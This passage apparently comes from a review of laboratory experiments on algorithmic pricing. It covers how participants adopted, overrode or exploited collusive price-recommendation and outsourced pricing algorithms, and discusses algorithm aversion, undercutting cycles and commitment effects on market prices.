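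Recommendation and Outsourcing differed more in the share of markets with two algorithms than in the share of people who adopted one, because both people in a market have to adopt. If 82 per cent of people adopt and meet at random, both firms will have the algorithm in about 67 per cent of markets (0.82 × 0.82), compared with 28 per cent at 53 per cent adoption. The actual shares were close to this. Both firms adopted in 62 to 72 per cent of Recommendation markets, depending on the supergame, but in only about a quarter of Outsourcing markets after the first supergame. In about half of all Outsourcing markets, only one firm adopted.

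In markets with two adopters, the average price was about 2.5 in Recommendation, compared with 4 in Outsourcing. If prices had depended only on adoption, they would have been higher in Recommendation.

### Adopting and following

Adopting the algorithm in Outsourcing meant following it in every round, while adopting it in Recommendation meant only seeing a suggested price. The average profits per round over all five supergames show the effect of this difference.

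| | Outsourcing | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms adopted | 120 each | 69 each |
| Only one adopted: the adopter | 57 | 61 |
| Only one adopted: the other firm | 95 | 61 |
| Neither adopted | 50 each | 70 each |

In the Outsourcing treatment, participants who adopted the algorithm earned more on average than those who did not, both when their opponent adopted it (120 against 95) and when their opponent did not (57 against 50). In the Recommendation treatment, adopters earned more when their opponent adopted (69 against 61) but less when their opponent did not (61 against 70, though the 70 comes from few markets). The algorithm was more popular in Recommendation, even though its users gained less from it there. However, participants chose whether to adopt, so these differences don't cleanly measure the benefit of adopting.

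One reason is that people in Recommendation could adopt the algorithm without having to follow it. Even those who did not intend to follow its suggestions could use them as a clue to what a rival with the same algorithm would be told to charge. The 82 per cent who adopted it therefore include people who trusted the algorithm, people who were curious, and perhaps some who wanted to know when to undercut a rival.

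Participants in Recommendation also had trouble telling whether their opponent had adopted the algorithm. After each supergame, their average estimate of the likelihood was 59 per cent when the opponent had adopted it and 46 per cent when the opponent had not. In Outsourcing, the averages were 81 and 38 per cent. Normann and colleagues call adopters' rejection of individual suggestions "advice-specific algorithm aversion", but some adopters may have trusted the advice and rejected it to take the rival's customers.

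The forecasting experiments avoided much of this problem by limiting what adopters could change. In the first study, people who chose the model and could make only limited changes, in size or number, moved its forecasts by about 5 percentiles on average. A fourth group, who all saw the model's forecasts and could change them freely, moved them by 8. Such a limit would help less with a pricing algorithm. Moving a forecast by 2 percentiles changes its accuracy only slightly, but in the laboratory market a price cut from 4 to 3 takes every customer from a rival who stays at 4. Even a slider limited to 30 per cent, like the one on the vehicle platform, would allow that cut.

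## What happens when users repeatedly override price recommendations?

When two users of the same pricing algorithm keep overriding it, they can hold prices down for many rounds, even if both want them to rise. In Normann and colleagues' Recommendation treatment, users often undercut when the algorithm recommended the high price and charged too much when it recommended the low one. Pairs of users therefore earned only 57 per cent of what they would have earned by always following it.

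### One market, round by round

The algorithm's win-stay lose-shift rule recommends a price of 4 after both firms charge 4 or both charge 1, and a price of 1 after any other round. The table follows two firms that both use the algorithm, so they see the same recommendation. The prices they charge are invented, but the recommendations and profits follow from the rules of the experiment.

| Round | Recommendation | A charges | B charges | A earns | B earns |
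|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 180 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 120 | 120 |

Firm A undercuts firm B in round 1, then accepts the punishment price of 1 in round 2. Firm B, which earned nothing in round 1, stays at 4, perhaps hoping that A will return to 4. Because the two prices differ, the recommendation stays at 1. In round 3, A raises its price to 4 just as B drops to 1, so their prices differ again. The recommendation returns to 4 only after both firms charge 1 in the same round.

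Over the five rounds, A earns 390 and B earns 210. If both had followed the algorithm from round 2, A would have earned 570 and B 390. The two refusals therefore cost each firm 180, whereas the original undercut would have cost A only 30 if both firms had complied afterwards.

The firms could also have stopped the algorithm from recommending 1 by both charging 4 in the same round, but matching at any other price would not have worked. If they had settled on 3, where each earns 90, the algorithm would still have recommended 1.

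Even a moderate rate of overriding slows recovery. Suppose each of two users overrides a recommended price of 1 with a probability of 0.35, independently of the other. Both then comply in about 42 per cent of rounds (0.65 × 0.65), so a punishment phase lasts about 2.4 rounds on average (1 ÷ 0.42), compared with one round if both always complied.

### How often users overrode the algorithm

In the experiment, when the recommended price was 1, users charged more in 32 to 43 per cent of cases, depending on the supergame. When the recommended price was 4, they followed it in 50 to 79 per cent of cases. Users who overrode the 1 charged 1.66 more on average, or about 2.7, and those who overrode the 4 charged 2.21 less, or about 1.8.

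Punishment phases in the Recommendation treatment lasted 1.91 rounds on average. They were longer in mixed markets, where one of the two people saw no recommendation and had to work out that a price of 1 would end the phase. The table gives phase lengths in rounds, with mixed markets in Outsourcing for comparison.

| | Mean | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, both adopted | 1.68 | 1 | 39 |
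| Recommendation, one adopted | 3.06 | 2 | 25 |
| Outsourcing, one adopted | 1.25 | 1 | 7 |

When both firms had adopted the algorithm, the average phase was shorter than the 2.4 rounds in the illustration, and half of all phases lasted a single round. This could happen if a few pairs did most of the overriding and had very long phases, while the other pairs usually complied and went through many short ones.

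The phase lengths in the table understate how long low prices lasted. Normann and colleagues count a punishment phase as over once the recommendation returns to 4, whether or not anyone then charges 4. If two users both stay at 1, they will see a recommendation of 4 in every round, and no punishment will be counted. Phases can therefore be short even though the average market price in these markets is about 2.5.

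After their first punishment phase in a supergame, only 37 per cent of users followed the recommendation to return to a price of 4. If two users each follow it with that probability, independently, both return about one time in seven. Otherwise, at least one stays low, and any user who did go up to 4 earns nothing and has a reason not to try again.

Earnings barely changed with experience. When both firms adopted the algorithm, each earned 65 per round in the first supergame and 66 in the last. By the last supergame, firms earned similar amounts with or without the algorithm. In mixed markets the adopter earned 69 and the other firm 67, and in the few markets without an adopter each firm earned 66. Firms in Baseline were earning about 94. Since participants who received no recommendations in the last supergame also earned little, overrides within a market cannot fully explain the low earnings.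 Participants may have learned in earlier supergames not to expect cooperation, and carried that expectation into markets where nobody used the algorithm.

### Why did users reject the advice?

Normann and colleagues attribute the pattern to advice-specific algorithm aversion, in which people accept the algorithm in principle but reject particular recommendations, especially when following them looks costly. People often lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. A user who follows a recommendation to charge 4 and earns nothing because the rival charged 3 may see the recommendation as a mistake.

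The behaviour fits this description, but people who have nothing against algorithms could behave the same way. No group in the experiment received the same recommendations from a human adviser, so we can't tell whether users would have trusted a person more.

When users overrode a recommendation, they deviated from it by about as much in the last supergame as in the first. Those who overrode a recommended price of 1 exceeded it by an average of 1.52 in the first supergame and 1.49 in the last, while those who overrode a 4 went below it by 2.55 and 2.61. Some users may not have understood the rule, since the instructions did not state what the algorithm would recommend after which prices. Users had to work out from the practice rounds that a price of 1 was the way back to 4. But that confusion should have faded with practice, and there is little sign that it did.

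However, people can still make mistakes even after a full explanation. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting always pays more in a single round but mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection. Participants knew that their opponent was a computer that would cooperate until they first defected and then never cooperate again. Yet between 40 and 54 per cent of them, depending on the sample, went back to cooperating at least once after defecting, even though this could only lose them money. A user who charges 4 when the algorithm recommends 1 may be making a similar mistake, though in the pricing market the rival might also charge 4.

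Doubt about the rival explains more of the pattern, because following the algorithm pays only if the rival follows it as well. Suppose the rival follows every recommendation with probability *q*, drops below 3 when overriding a 4, and goes above 1 when overriding a 1. A user who undercuts a recommended 4 by charging 3 gains 60 if the rival charges 4, but the next recommendation will then be 1 instead of 4. For a user who complies in that next round, the expected profit is 120*q* if the recommendation is 4, and 30*q* + 60(1 − *q*) if it is 1. The difference is 150*q* − 60. After that round, the chance of a recommendation of 4 is the same on either path, so undercutting has no further cost. With a 95 per cent chance of another round, following the 4 is worthwhile only if

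0.95 × (150*q* − 60) ≥ 60

which requires *q* to be at least 0.82. Users' actual rates of compliance, with either recommendation, were below that in every supergame. Against a typical user of the algorithm, then, it paid to undercut. Someone who knew that their rival was unusually reliable should still have followed the advice, but users could hardly tell whether a rival had even adopted the algorithm.

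The size of the overrides supports the same conclusion. A user who expects the rival to charge 4 should charge 3 and earn 180. The average of about 1.8 better fits a user who expects the rival to drop to 3 or 2. Doubt about the rival's price can even justify charging more than a recommended 1. If the rival charges 1 with a probability of 0.65 and 3 otherwise, a price of 1 earns 40.5 on average in that round and a price of 2 earns 42, although charging 2 also prolongs the punishment.

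*Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (Cason and Sharma, 2006) tested whether people resist recommendations because they doubt that others will follow theirs, or for other reasons. Players received private recommendations in the hawk-dove game, where each player does best by pressing on while the other yields, but both do badly if both press on. They resisted certain recommendations when facing other people but followed them when facing robots that always complied, even if a real person received the robot's earnings. Concern about the other player's earnings therefore does not explain the resistance. Normann and colleagues had no such treatment and used a different game, but this experiment is the most direct evidence available on why people reject advice that would benefit everyone if everyone took it.

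When one user overrides a price recommendation, the rival has a reason to expect another override. Once both users expect overrides, overriding is the right choice for each of them. Algorithm aversion or confusion may have caused some of the early overrides, but the cycle can continue without either.

### Recommendations that nobody had to adopt

Hunold and Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion*, did not let sellers choose whether to adopt the algorithm. In two of their three main treatments, all sellers in a market saw a shared recommended price each round, which they could ignore. Sellers in the third treatment received no recommendations.

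The experiment took place in Düsseldorf between February 2020 and August 2021, with 54 participants in each treatment and 162 in total. Each market had three sellers, 30 customers and whole-number prices from 1 to 10, and customers bought from the cheapest seller. Participants played three supergames, of 27, 8 and 18 rounds, and never met the same person in more than one. They knew that everyone in their market received the same recommendation and that the algorithm aimed to maximise the sellers' joint profits over the whole game. As in the study by Normann and colleagues, the instructions did not explain the algorithm's rule.

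Hunold and Werner chose three sellers because collusion is unlikely in markets of that size without help. If all three charge 10, each earns 100, but a seller who charges 9 instead earns 270. At any shared price above 1, a seller earns more in that round by undercutting the others, so 1 is the only competitive price.

The RecTheory algorithm recommends a price of 10 until a seller charges something else. It then recommends 1 for three rounds before returning to 10, regardless of what sellers charge during those rounds. Undercutting gains a seller 170, while each round of punishment costs the seller 90 by reducing earnings from 100 to 10. After accounting for the chance that the game ends first, two rounds of punishment cost about 167, just too little to deter undercutting, but three cost about 244, so following RecTheory is an equilibrium.

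The other algorithm, RecSoft, is based on the observation that people rarely punish each other so harshly. It also recommends 10 at first, but after a round in which the sellers' prices differ, it recommends the lowest of them. If two sellers charge 10 and one charges 9, the next recommendation is 9. Once all three charge the same price, it recommends 10 again.

This makes the punishment very mild. A seller who charges 9 earns 270 in that round and, if everyone follows the next recommendation, 90 in the next, compared with 100 in each round for staying at 10. Hunold and Werner prove in their online appendix that following RecSoft is not an equilibrium, but its designers thought people might prefer a gentler rule.

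### What the two algorithms did to prices

Both algorithms influenced sellers' prices, but sellers did not always follow the recommendations. They most often charged exactly the recommended price. When the recommendation rose by 1, sellers' prices rose on average by 0.57 under RecTheory and 0.22 under RecSoft, though this difference was no longer significant by the last supergame.

Sellers overrode the recommendations in the same directions as in the two-firm experiment. Under RecTheory, they charged an average of 1.6 less than recommended when the recommended price was 10, and 2.6 more when it was 1. Under RecSoft, they charged 5.6 less when the recommended price was 10, and 1.0 more when it was lower.

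RecSoft reduced the market price by 1.53 on average compared with no recommendations, a statistically significant effect. The average price was 0.44 higher with RecTheory than with no recommendations, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The table shows how average market prices varied among the six matching groups in each treatment.

| | No recommendation | RecTheory | RecSoft |
|---|---|---|---|
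| Highest group | 4.94 | 7.96 | 3.50 |
| Median | 4.42 | 4.71 | 2.77 |
| Lowest group | 2.62 | 1.45 | 1.71 |

Under RecSoft, even the highest group average fell below the median of the other two treatments. Prices usually began to fall immediately. In 86 per cent of the markets that received recommendations, at least one seller departed from the recommended 10 in the first round, and RecSoft's average recommendation for the second round was 5.33. Sellers could still profit by undercutting at that level, so they undercut again and the next recommendation fell in response. In the first supergame, the recommendation took an average of 5.44 rounds to return to 10 after the first departure.

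By then many sellers had stopped paying attention to the recommendations. Once all three charged 1, their prices matched, so RecSoft recommended 10 again, but they kept charging 1. When RecSoft recommended more than 5, the most common gap between the recommendation and a seller's price was 9. Recommendations to return to the high price also failed in the two-firm experiment, where most users ignored the first recommendation to charge 4 after a punishment.

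Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, help explain why sellers ignored RecSoft. They gave people private recommendations in Chicken, also called the hawk-dove game. According to the working-paper version, people follow a third party's recommendations only if these form an equilibrium and pay more than the equilibria available without them. RecSoft's recommendations don't meet both conditions. But this doesn't explain why prices were lower than in markets without recommendations, since prices should have been similar if sellers simply disregarded RecSoft.

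Two smaller treatments, with 36 participants each, suggest what else was wrong. One algorithm recommended 10 in every round. The other recommended 1 for a single round after any departure, then returned to 10. Both produced prices similar to those without recommendations. Neither algorithm deters undercutting, so following its recommendations is not an equilibrium, but that alone was not enough to lower prices. However, neither algorithm lowers its recommendations to match sellers' prices or waits for sellers to agree before recommending 10 again.

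Across the two experiments, only RecSoft and win-stay lose-shift lowered prices. Under both rules, a low recommendation can last until every seller charges the same price, so one seller's override keeps it in place for everyone. Under RecTheory and the one-round version, it ends after a fixed time. How the punishment ends may matter more than how harsh it is, since win-stay lose-shift and RecSoft both lowered prices even though the first drops the recommendation straight to 1 and the second lowers it in steps. However, the small treatments could easily have missed a moderate effect.

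### Why RecTheory's results spread out

RecTheory made some markets more collusive and others more competitive. The variance of group averages was 4.85, compared with 0.65 without recommendations, a statistically significant difference even with six groups in each treatment. In most markets, someone undercut in the first round and the price then fell for three rounds. When the recommendation went back to 10, sellers in the more successful groups mostly followed it, and prices stayed high. In the other groups, someone undercut again each time, which started another three rounds of punishment. Prices in those groups never recovered, even in later supergames.

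A fixed punishment lets sellers start again every few rounds, and what they do then depends on what they expect of each other. If the first return to 10 holds, everyone has reason to trust the next recommendation, but if it fails, anyone who followed it has earned nothing. The same rule can therefore lead one group to follow recommendations more and a similar group to follow them less.

After the experiment, Hunold and Werner also asked participants to rate their willingness to punish unfair behaviour even if they would lose out themselves. RecTheory lowered prices in markets where this willingness was low and appeared to raise them where it was high, though the increase was not statistically significant. Hunold and Werner suggest that people who would not normally punish were drawn into punishments they could not recover from.

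This result is suggestive at best. The analysis was exploratory and covered six personality measures. A similar result for patience disappeared by the last supergame. Participants also answered the personality questions after playing, so a bad experience may have changed how they described themselves.

### Advice on a rule instead of a price

All of these algorithms let users decide in every round whether to follow the recommendation. Hillenbrand and colleagues instead offered some sellers a complete pricing rule, which they could decline at the start but not override during the next 50 periods. The researchers explained on the dashboard that both sellers could earn more by choosing tit-for-tat with an opening price of 10, and sellers could select this rule with one click.

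Most sellers declined the offer, and only 40 per cent of submitted rules were of the tit-for-tat type. Yet on a scale from 2 to 10, the average market price was 3.43 without the offer and 1.85 higher with it. Sellers who accepted could not abandon the rule after the first price cut, so their opponents did not have to wonder whether they would. Opponents still did not know whether a seller had accepted, and the price depended on that. When Hillenbrand and colleagues ran first-supergame rules from sellers with the offer against rules from sellers without it, the price was only 0.63 higher than when neither seller had the offer.

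## Why do rivals undercut an algorithm when cooperating would pay more?

In Normann and colleagues' Outsourcing treatment, a firm whose rival had handed its pricing to the algorithm could earn the most by charging 4 in every round. Only about a quarter of these firms did so consistently. More than a third repeatedly undercut the algorithm, which reduced their own profits a little and the algorithm user's profits far more. Normann and colleagues conclude that the undercutters wanted to beat their opponent. Other experiments suggest that many may have misjudged what undercutting would earn, or felt free to take advantage of a machine.

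### The undercutting cycle

The algorithm goes back to a price of 4 as soon as both firms have charged 1 in the same round. A rival can therefore undercut it, accept one round of punishment, and undercut it again.

| Round | Algorithm charges | Rival charges | Algorithm's user earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 180 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 180 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 |

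The rival averages 105 per round and the user 15, but each would earn 120 if the rival always charged 4. The price customers pay alternates between 3 and 1, averaging 2, which is half the collusive price.

The supergame may end after any round, which helps the undercutter slightly because the 180 comes first. Even so, with a 95 per cent chance of another round, a rival who starts the cycle in round 1 can expect to earn about 2,140 over the supergame, compared with 2,400 from cooperating. The user can expect about 290 instead of 2,400.

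Over the five supergames, Outsourcing had 127 mixed markets. Rivals used the cycle in 44 of them, or 34.6 per cent, while 26.6 per cent of rivals cooperated consistently. The rest did neither. Adopters earned 21.1 per round when they faced the cycle and 90.4 when they did not. The 21.1 is a little above the theoretical 15, as expected if rivals sometimes deviated from the cycle. In the fifth supergame, the cycle was common enough to make the average price across all Outsourcing markets zigzag from round to round.

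An adopter who could override the algorithm could have defended against a rival who alternates between 3 and 1. Charging 2 whenever the rival is due to charge 3 earns 120 in that round and 30 in the next, an average of 75. In Outsourcing, adopters could not override the algorithm, which returned to 4 each time and lost every customer.

### Why adopters gave up

Adopting the algorithm in Outsourcing paid more on average than pricing by hand in both the first and last supergames. The table shows average profits per round in those supergames and the share of participants who adopted.

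| | Supergame 1 | Supergame 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms adopted | 120 each | 120 each |
| Only one adopted: the adopter | 55 | 72 |
| Only one adopted: the other firm | 96 | 101 |
| Neither adopted | 49 each | 43 each |
| Participants who adopted | 70% | 47% |

Yet in the first supergame, 59.1 per cent of adopters who faced a person earned less than the average when two people played without the algorithm. In later supergames, the share ranged from 43.5 to 76.0 per cent.

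Adopters' results in mixed markets were so uneven that most could earn less than this benchmark even though their average was above it. Suppose ten adopters each face a person. Six earn 21 per round because their rival repeatedly undercuts them, and four earn 105 because their rival mostly cooperates. Their average is 54.6, which is above the benchmark of 49, but six of the ten earn much less than 49. These numbers are invented, but the average and the share of adopters below the benchmark are close to the actual figures in the first supergame.

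Participants saw their own results, not the averages. An adopter who encountered the cycle earned very little and could see the rival earning several times as much. Even on average, the rival in a mixed market earned about two thirds more than the adopter. An earlier experiment by Normann and Sternberg also found that firms with an algorithm earned less than their rivals. Normann and colleagues argue that these experiences discouraged people from adopting the algorithm again.

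Each person who stops adopting the algorithm makes it riskier for the remaining adopters, who become more likely to face someone pricing by hand. Assuming opponents are matched at random, an adopter's chance of facing such a person rose from 30 per cent in the first supergame to 53 per cent in the last. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* raises this concern more broadly.

According to the 2026 review, if people exploit cooperative AI agents, the resulting distrust could limit the use of these agents even where they would be beneficial.

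Undercutting plausibly contributed to the fall in adoption, but the paper reports no test of whether the adopters who were undercut were the ones who quit. Average profits do not seem to explain the fall. Based on the figures in the table, someone who met a random opponent in the first supergame could expect to earn about 18 more per round by adopting than by pricing by hand. By the last supergame, this advantage had grown to about 24, yet far fewer people adopted. The comparison is rough because participants chose for themselves whether to adopt. Adoption also fell in Recommendation, though more slowly, and adopters there earned about as much as their rivals in mixed markets, so one-sided undercutting is unlikely to be the only reason for the decline.

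### How rivals recognise an algorithm

To use the cycle, a rival must at least suspect that the algorithm sets the other firm's prices. The rival learns little by charging 4 from the start, since a cooperative person would also keep charging 4, but learns much more by undercutting. If the rival charges 3 and then 1, the algorithm charges 4, then 1, then 4 again. A person who had just lost every customer might also drop to 1, but would be less likely to jump straight back to 4. Normann and colleagues note that people rarely use win-stay lose-shift in similar games, which makes the pattern easier to recognise.

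Everyone in the algorithm treatments had also seen this pattern in the practice rounds. According to Normann and colleagues, some participants in Outsourcing began a supergame by checking whether their opponent had adopted the algorithm. The obvious check is to play the first two steps of the cycle, so a rival who has done this has already earned 180 and only needs to repeat it.

The same check can also lower prices when neither person uses an algorithm. If both start by undercutting, each may take the other for an aggressive competitor. Normann and colleagues suggest this as one reason prices were so low in Outsourcing markets with no adopters. Another possible reason is that more competitive people turned the algorithm down. People who had used the cycle or suffered from it in earlier supergames may also have become less willing to cooperate with anyone.

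Participants were better at telling whether an opponent had used the algorithm in Outsourcing than in Recommendation. In Outsourcing, they put the chance that an opponent had used it about 43 points higher, on average, when the opponent had actually used it. In Recommendation, the gap was only about 13 points.

In the Recommendation treatment, estimates about opponents who had not adopted the algorithm were statistically no more accurate than answering 50 per cent every time. Participants also underestimated how many people adopted it. More than four in five in that treatment did, so even someone who had learned nothing from an opponent's prices would have done well to answer 80 per cent.

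Overrides explain much of the difference between the treatments. Adopters in Recommendation who charged 3 when the algorithm recommended 4, or 4 when it recommended 1, produced a series of prices that looked like a person's. Rivals could not count on them to charge 1 after a price cut, or to return to 4 afterwards, so the cycle was also harder to carry out. In mixed markets, the power to override did little to raise adopters' own earnings, but it removed the large advantage their rivals had in Outsourcing.

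Participants gave their estimates at the end of each supergame, so the estimates show what they had worked out by then, not what they believed when they first undercut. A rival who charges 3 in the opening round may be guarding against a stranger who might do the same. That caution cannot explain why someone would keep undercutting after recognising the algorithm, since by then they could predict its response to any price.

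### Did rivals want to beat their opponent?

Normann and colleagues argue that rivals knew cooperation was in their best interest, because they had read about the algorithm, seen its past profits and practised against it. If so, those who undercut it anyway must have wanted something other than money, and the researchers suggest "a preference for outperforming the opponent". They infer this motive from the prices, and the experiment had no treatment designed to isolate it.

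A person with that motive should choose the cycle. A rival can get ahead of the algorithm only when the algorithm charges 4, and then by at most 180. If the rival charges anything other than 4, the algorithm charges 1 in the next round, when the rival can do no better than draw level. The cycle's average lead of 90 per round is therefore the largest anyone can sustain against this rule.

The motive would not have to be strong. A rival who uses the cycle instead of cooperating gives up 15 per round and reduces the adopter's earnings by 105. Someone who would pay €1 to reduce an opponent's earnings by more than €7 would choose it. The sums were also small. Over the 21 rounds of the last supergame, a rival who always used the cycle would have earned €1.71 less than by cooperating, and the adopter would have lost €15.86. Those amounts counted only if the computer drew that supergame for payment,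 which had a one in five chance.

People sometimes give up earnings to reduce another player's. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either a generous co-player or an extortionate one, whose strategy claimed an excessive share of any gains from cooperation. Participants refused to cooperate fully with the extortionate co-player, which reduced their own earnings but reduced the co-player's more. They were responding to unfair treatment, whereas the pricing algorithm offers an equal split at the highest possible price, so a rival has no similar reason to punish it.

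### Taking advantage of a machine

To support their explanation, Normann and colleagues cite experiments in which people exploited cooperative AI. In *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), people played one-off games for money with either another person or an AI agent. In one game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chose between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. Of the second players who were trusted, 75 per cent chose the equal split when their partner was a person, but only 34 per cent when it was an AI.

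In a prisoner's dilemma, 49 per cent of participants cooperated with a person and 36 per cent with an AI. Distrust does not explain the difference, because participants expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a person.

The researchers also tested whether people wanted to outscore the machine. They used a stag hunt, a game in which two players who cooperate earn 100 points each, while a player who defects against a cooperative partner earns 50 and leaves the partner with nothing. The defector finishes ahead of the partner but earns 50 points less than by cooperating. Cooperation was almost as common with the AI (80 per cent) as with a person (86 per cent), and the difference was not statistically significant. Karpus and colleagues concluded that a desire to beat the machine was not the main reason people exploited it. People took advantage of the AI when they stood to gain from it.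 The pricing paper cites the study for nearly the opposite point.

However, players had to give up much more to get ahead in the stag hunt than in the pricing market. Reducing the partner's earnings by 100 points meant giving up 50, so the partner lost 2 points for every point the player gave up. In the undercutting cycle, the partner loses 7 for every 1. Someone with a mild wish to win could therefore cooperate in the stag hunt and still use the cycle. The stag hunt result is evidence against strong spite towards machines, but it doesn't rule out a weaker form.

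The two experiments also differ in who loses. In the main games of *Algorithm exploitation*, the AI's points benefited no particular person, and in another game, participants who exploited a cooperative AI reported less guilt than those who exploited a cooperative person. In the pricing experiment, the algorithm's profits belonged to another participant. Rivals may have felt guilty about reducing that participant's profits, or the algorithm may have made it easier to forget that a person was losing money. In follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the trust game, though they may treat an institution differently from a person in the same session.

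The tendency may also depend on where people live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those from the earlier American participants. The Japanese participants cooperated with AI agents as much as with people, and felt similarly about exploiting either. The pricing experiment took place in Germany, so rivals elsewhere might undercut an algorithm less often.

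Normann and colleagues also cite a survey of experiments with computer players as a source for spite. March (2019) reviewed 90 studies in the working-paper version, *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, and found that people generally behave more selfishly and more rationally towards computers than towards people, and often learn to exploit them. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) likewise found, in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, that the theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's choices better when they faced a profit-maximising AI. But selfishness is different from spite, and a selfish, fully rational rival would have charged 4 against this algorithm in every round. If people usually follow their incentives more closely against machines, the undercutting needs another explanation, such as a mistake about what those incentives were.

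### Undercutting by mistake

People undercut too often even when no one else's earnings depend on their choices. In Duffy and colleagues' experiment, participants played against a computer that stopped cooperating for good once they defected. They had to pass a quiz on the computer's rule before starting, and in each round the screen showed what the computer would do next.

The researchers varied the chance that each supergame would continue. The best plan was to cooperate throughout if that chance was above 50 per cent and to defect throughout if it was below. In a version with mostly long supergames, 101 students each made 99 choices. A student who cooperated every time would have made the best choice 88 times, but the average student did so only 57 times, and only three students played perfectly. When the chance of continuing was 85 per cent, more than a fifth of students defected in the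 first round, and many others started by cooperating and defected later.

Normann and colleagues mention this experiment as a parallel to their own results, but it weakens their argument that rivals acted out of spite. If people defect this often when no person loses by it, rivals in the pricing market could have undercut the algorithm without wanting to harm its user. Some participants may still have had a competitive motive, because the screen showed the computer's points next to their own and they may have enjoyed outscoring it.

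A desire to beat the computer would not explain why some participants cooperated when defecting paid more. When the chance of another round was only 40 per cent, defecting would have earned participants more and put them ahead of the computer, yet nearly half cooperated in the first round. Duffy and colleagues explain both kinds of error by inattention. In their model, people have only a rough idea of how much cooperation is worth in a particular game, so they also rely on their experience of similar situations. They respond to the incentives, but make more mistakes when the best choice is only slightly better than the alternative. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking made fewer clear errors and earned more.

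Some participants also seemed to guess when a supergame would end, so they could defect in the last round and escape punishment. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing", and it became more common with experience. The same gamble is tempting against the pricing algorithm because its punishment is short. Undercutting it once raises expected earnings if the current round has more than a one in three chance of being the last. The true chance was always one in twenty, but a participant who felt that a long supergame was due to end might have thought it was higher. After a wrong guess, a single round at 1 was enough to restore the price of 4, and the participant could try again.

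Random mistakes alone would not produce the cycle of undercutting, making peace and undercutting again. A rival who alternates between 3 and 1 for many rounds understands the algorithm's rule well enough to bring the price back to 4, but can still be wrong about which plan earns more. Duffy and colleagues' participants had no chance to show whether they would follow this cycle, because the computer never cooperated again after being undercut.

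Participants in the pricing experiment had less help with that comparison than Normann and colleagues suggest. The three practice supergames averaged only five rounds, and the cycle does well in short supergames. Over three rounds, it earns 390 and cooperating earns 360, while over five, both earn 600. The cycle falls clearly behind only in longer supergames, such as the 21-round one at the end of the experiment, where it earns 2,280 and cooperating earns 2,520. If each practice supergame lasted five rounds, a participant who tried both plans would have earned the same from each.

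The table of past profits also did not show participants that they could earn the top profit by charging 4 by hand. It listed that profit only for two firms that both used the algorithm. Its figure for a person facing the algorithm works out at about 89 per round, so a participant who averaged 105 with the cycle was doing better than they would expect from the table, and better than the average pair of people in any treatment. The instructions described the algorithm as designed not to be exploitable, but a participant earning seven times as much as its user had some reason to doubt that.

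A rival could therefore have settled on the cycle because it seemed to work, with no wish to harm anyone. A mild wish to win would have made the cycle more attractive, but the prices alone don't show whether the rival had one. Evidence from other experiments supports misjudgement, combined with a willingness to take advantage of machines, more than it supports spite strong enough to override a clear financial interest.

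## Do prices stay higher when nobody can override the algorithm?

When both firms in a two-firm market use the same collusive algorithm and nobody can override it, prices stay close to the maximum. The effect is much less predictable if some firms still set prices by hand. In experiments with one algorithm in the market, prices were higher, lower or not clearly different, depending on the number of firms and the algorithm's rule.

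### How a fixed rule can raise prices

A firm commits when it chooses a course of action in advance and gives up the power to change it. Commitment can raise prices even in a market that lasts only one round. In the two-firm market from the first section, customers pay at most 4. Suppose firm A installs a rule that copies firm B's price before customers buy, and nobody can change the rule. If B charges 3, so does A, and each earns 90. If B charges 4, each earns 120. B cannot take A's customers by charging less, so it charges 4, twice the highest competitive price.

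Now suppose A's manager can override the rule after seeing B's price. If B charges 4, the manager can charge 3 and earn 180 instead of 120, leaving B with nothing. If B expects this, it will charge no more than 2, because A gains nothing by undercutting that price. A's unchanged rule therefore no longer raises the price.

Occasional overrides weaken the commitment less. Suppose the manager undercuts in only a share *r* of the cases where doing so would raise profit. B then earns 120 × (1 − *r*) on average by charging 4 and 60 by charging 2, so it prefers 4 as long as *r* is below one half. Much of the commitment can therefore remain where overriding takes effort, as it does at Zalando.

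In a repeated market, commitment also makes threats more believable. Under the one-round punishment described earlier, both firms charge 1 after a price cut and earn 30 each. If they went straight back to 4, they would earn 120 each, so a manager who can override the algorithm has a reason to call off the punishment. A rival who expects that has little to lose by undercutting. An algorithm that nobody can override carries out the punishment anyway, but it also returns to 4 after each punishment, even if the rival keeps undercutting it.

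Economists have modelled this kind of commitment. Collina and colleagues summarise Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) as a model in which algorithms respond to a competitor's current price, and firms commit to them because they cannot update them often. Leisten's *Algorithmic competition, with humans* (2024) models a market with human decision-makers and algorithms that respond to other firms' prices. The game is static, so prices do not depend on the history of play. As in the copying example, a firm in such a model can influence its rival's price without threatening to retaliate later.

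### Experiments that assigned the algorithm

Werner, who trained the algorithm that Normann and colleagues later used, assigned it to firms instead of letting them choose whether to use it. In the 2021 online experiment, 313 people played three supergames of 25, 17 and 11 rounds in markets with two or three firms. Everyone knew which firms used the algorithm. Participants whose firm used it made no decisions but received its profit, so undercutting the algorithm reduced another participant's earnings.

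In two-firm markets, the algorithm did not significantly change the average price, but it supported a high price in some markets and not in others. Werner estimated that, in the last supergame, about 61 per cent of people playing against the algorithm always charged 4, 29 per cent used the undercutting cycle, and 10 per cent always charged 1.

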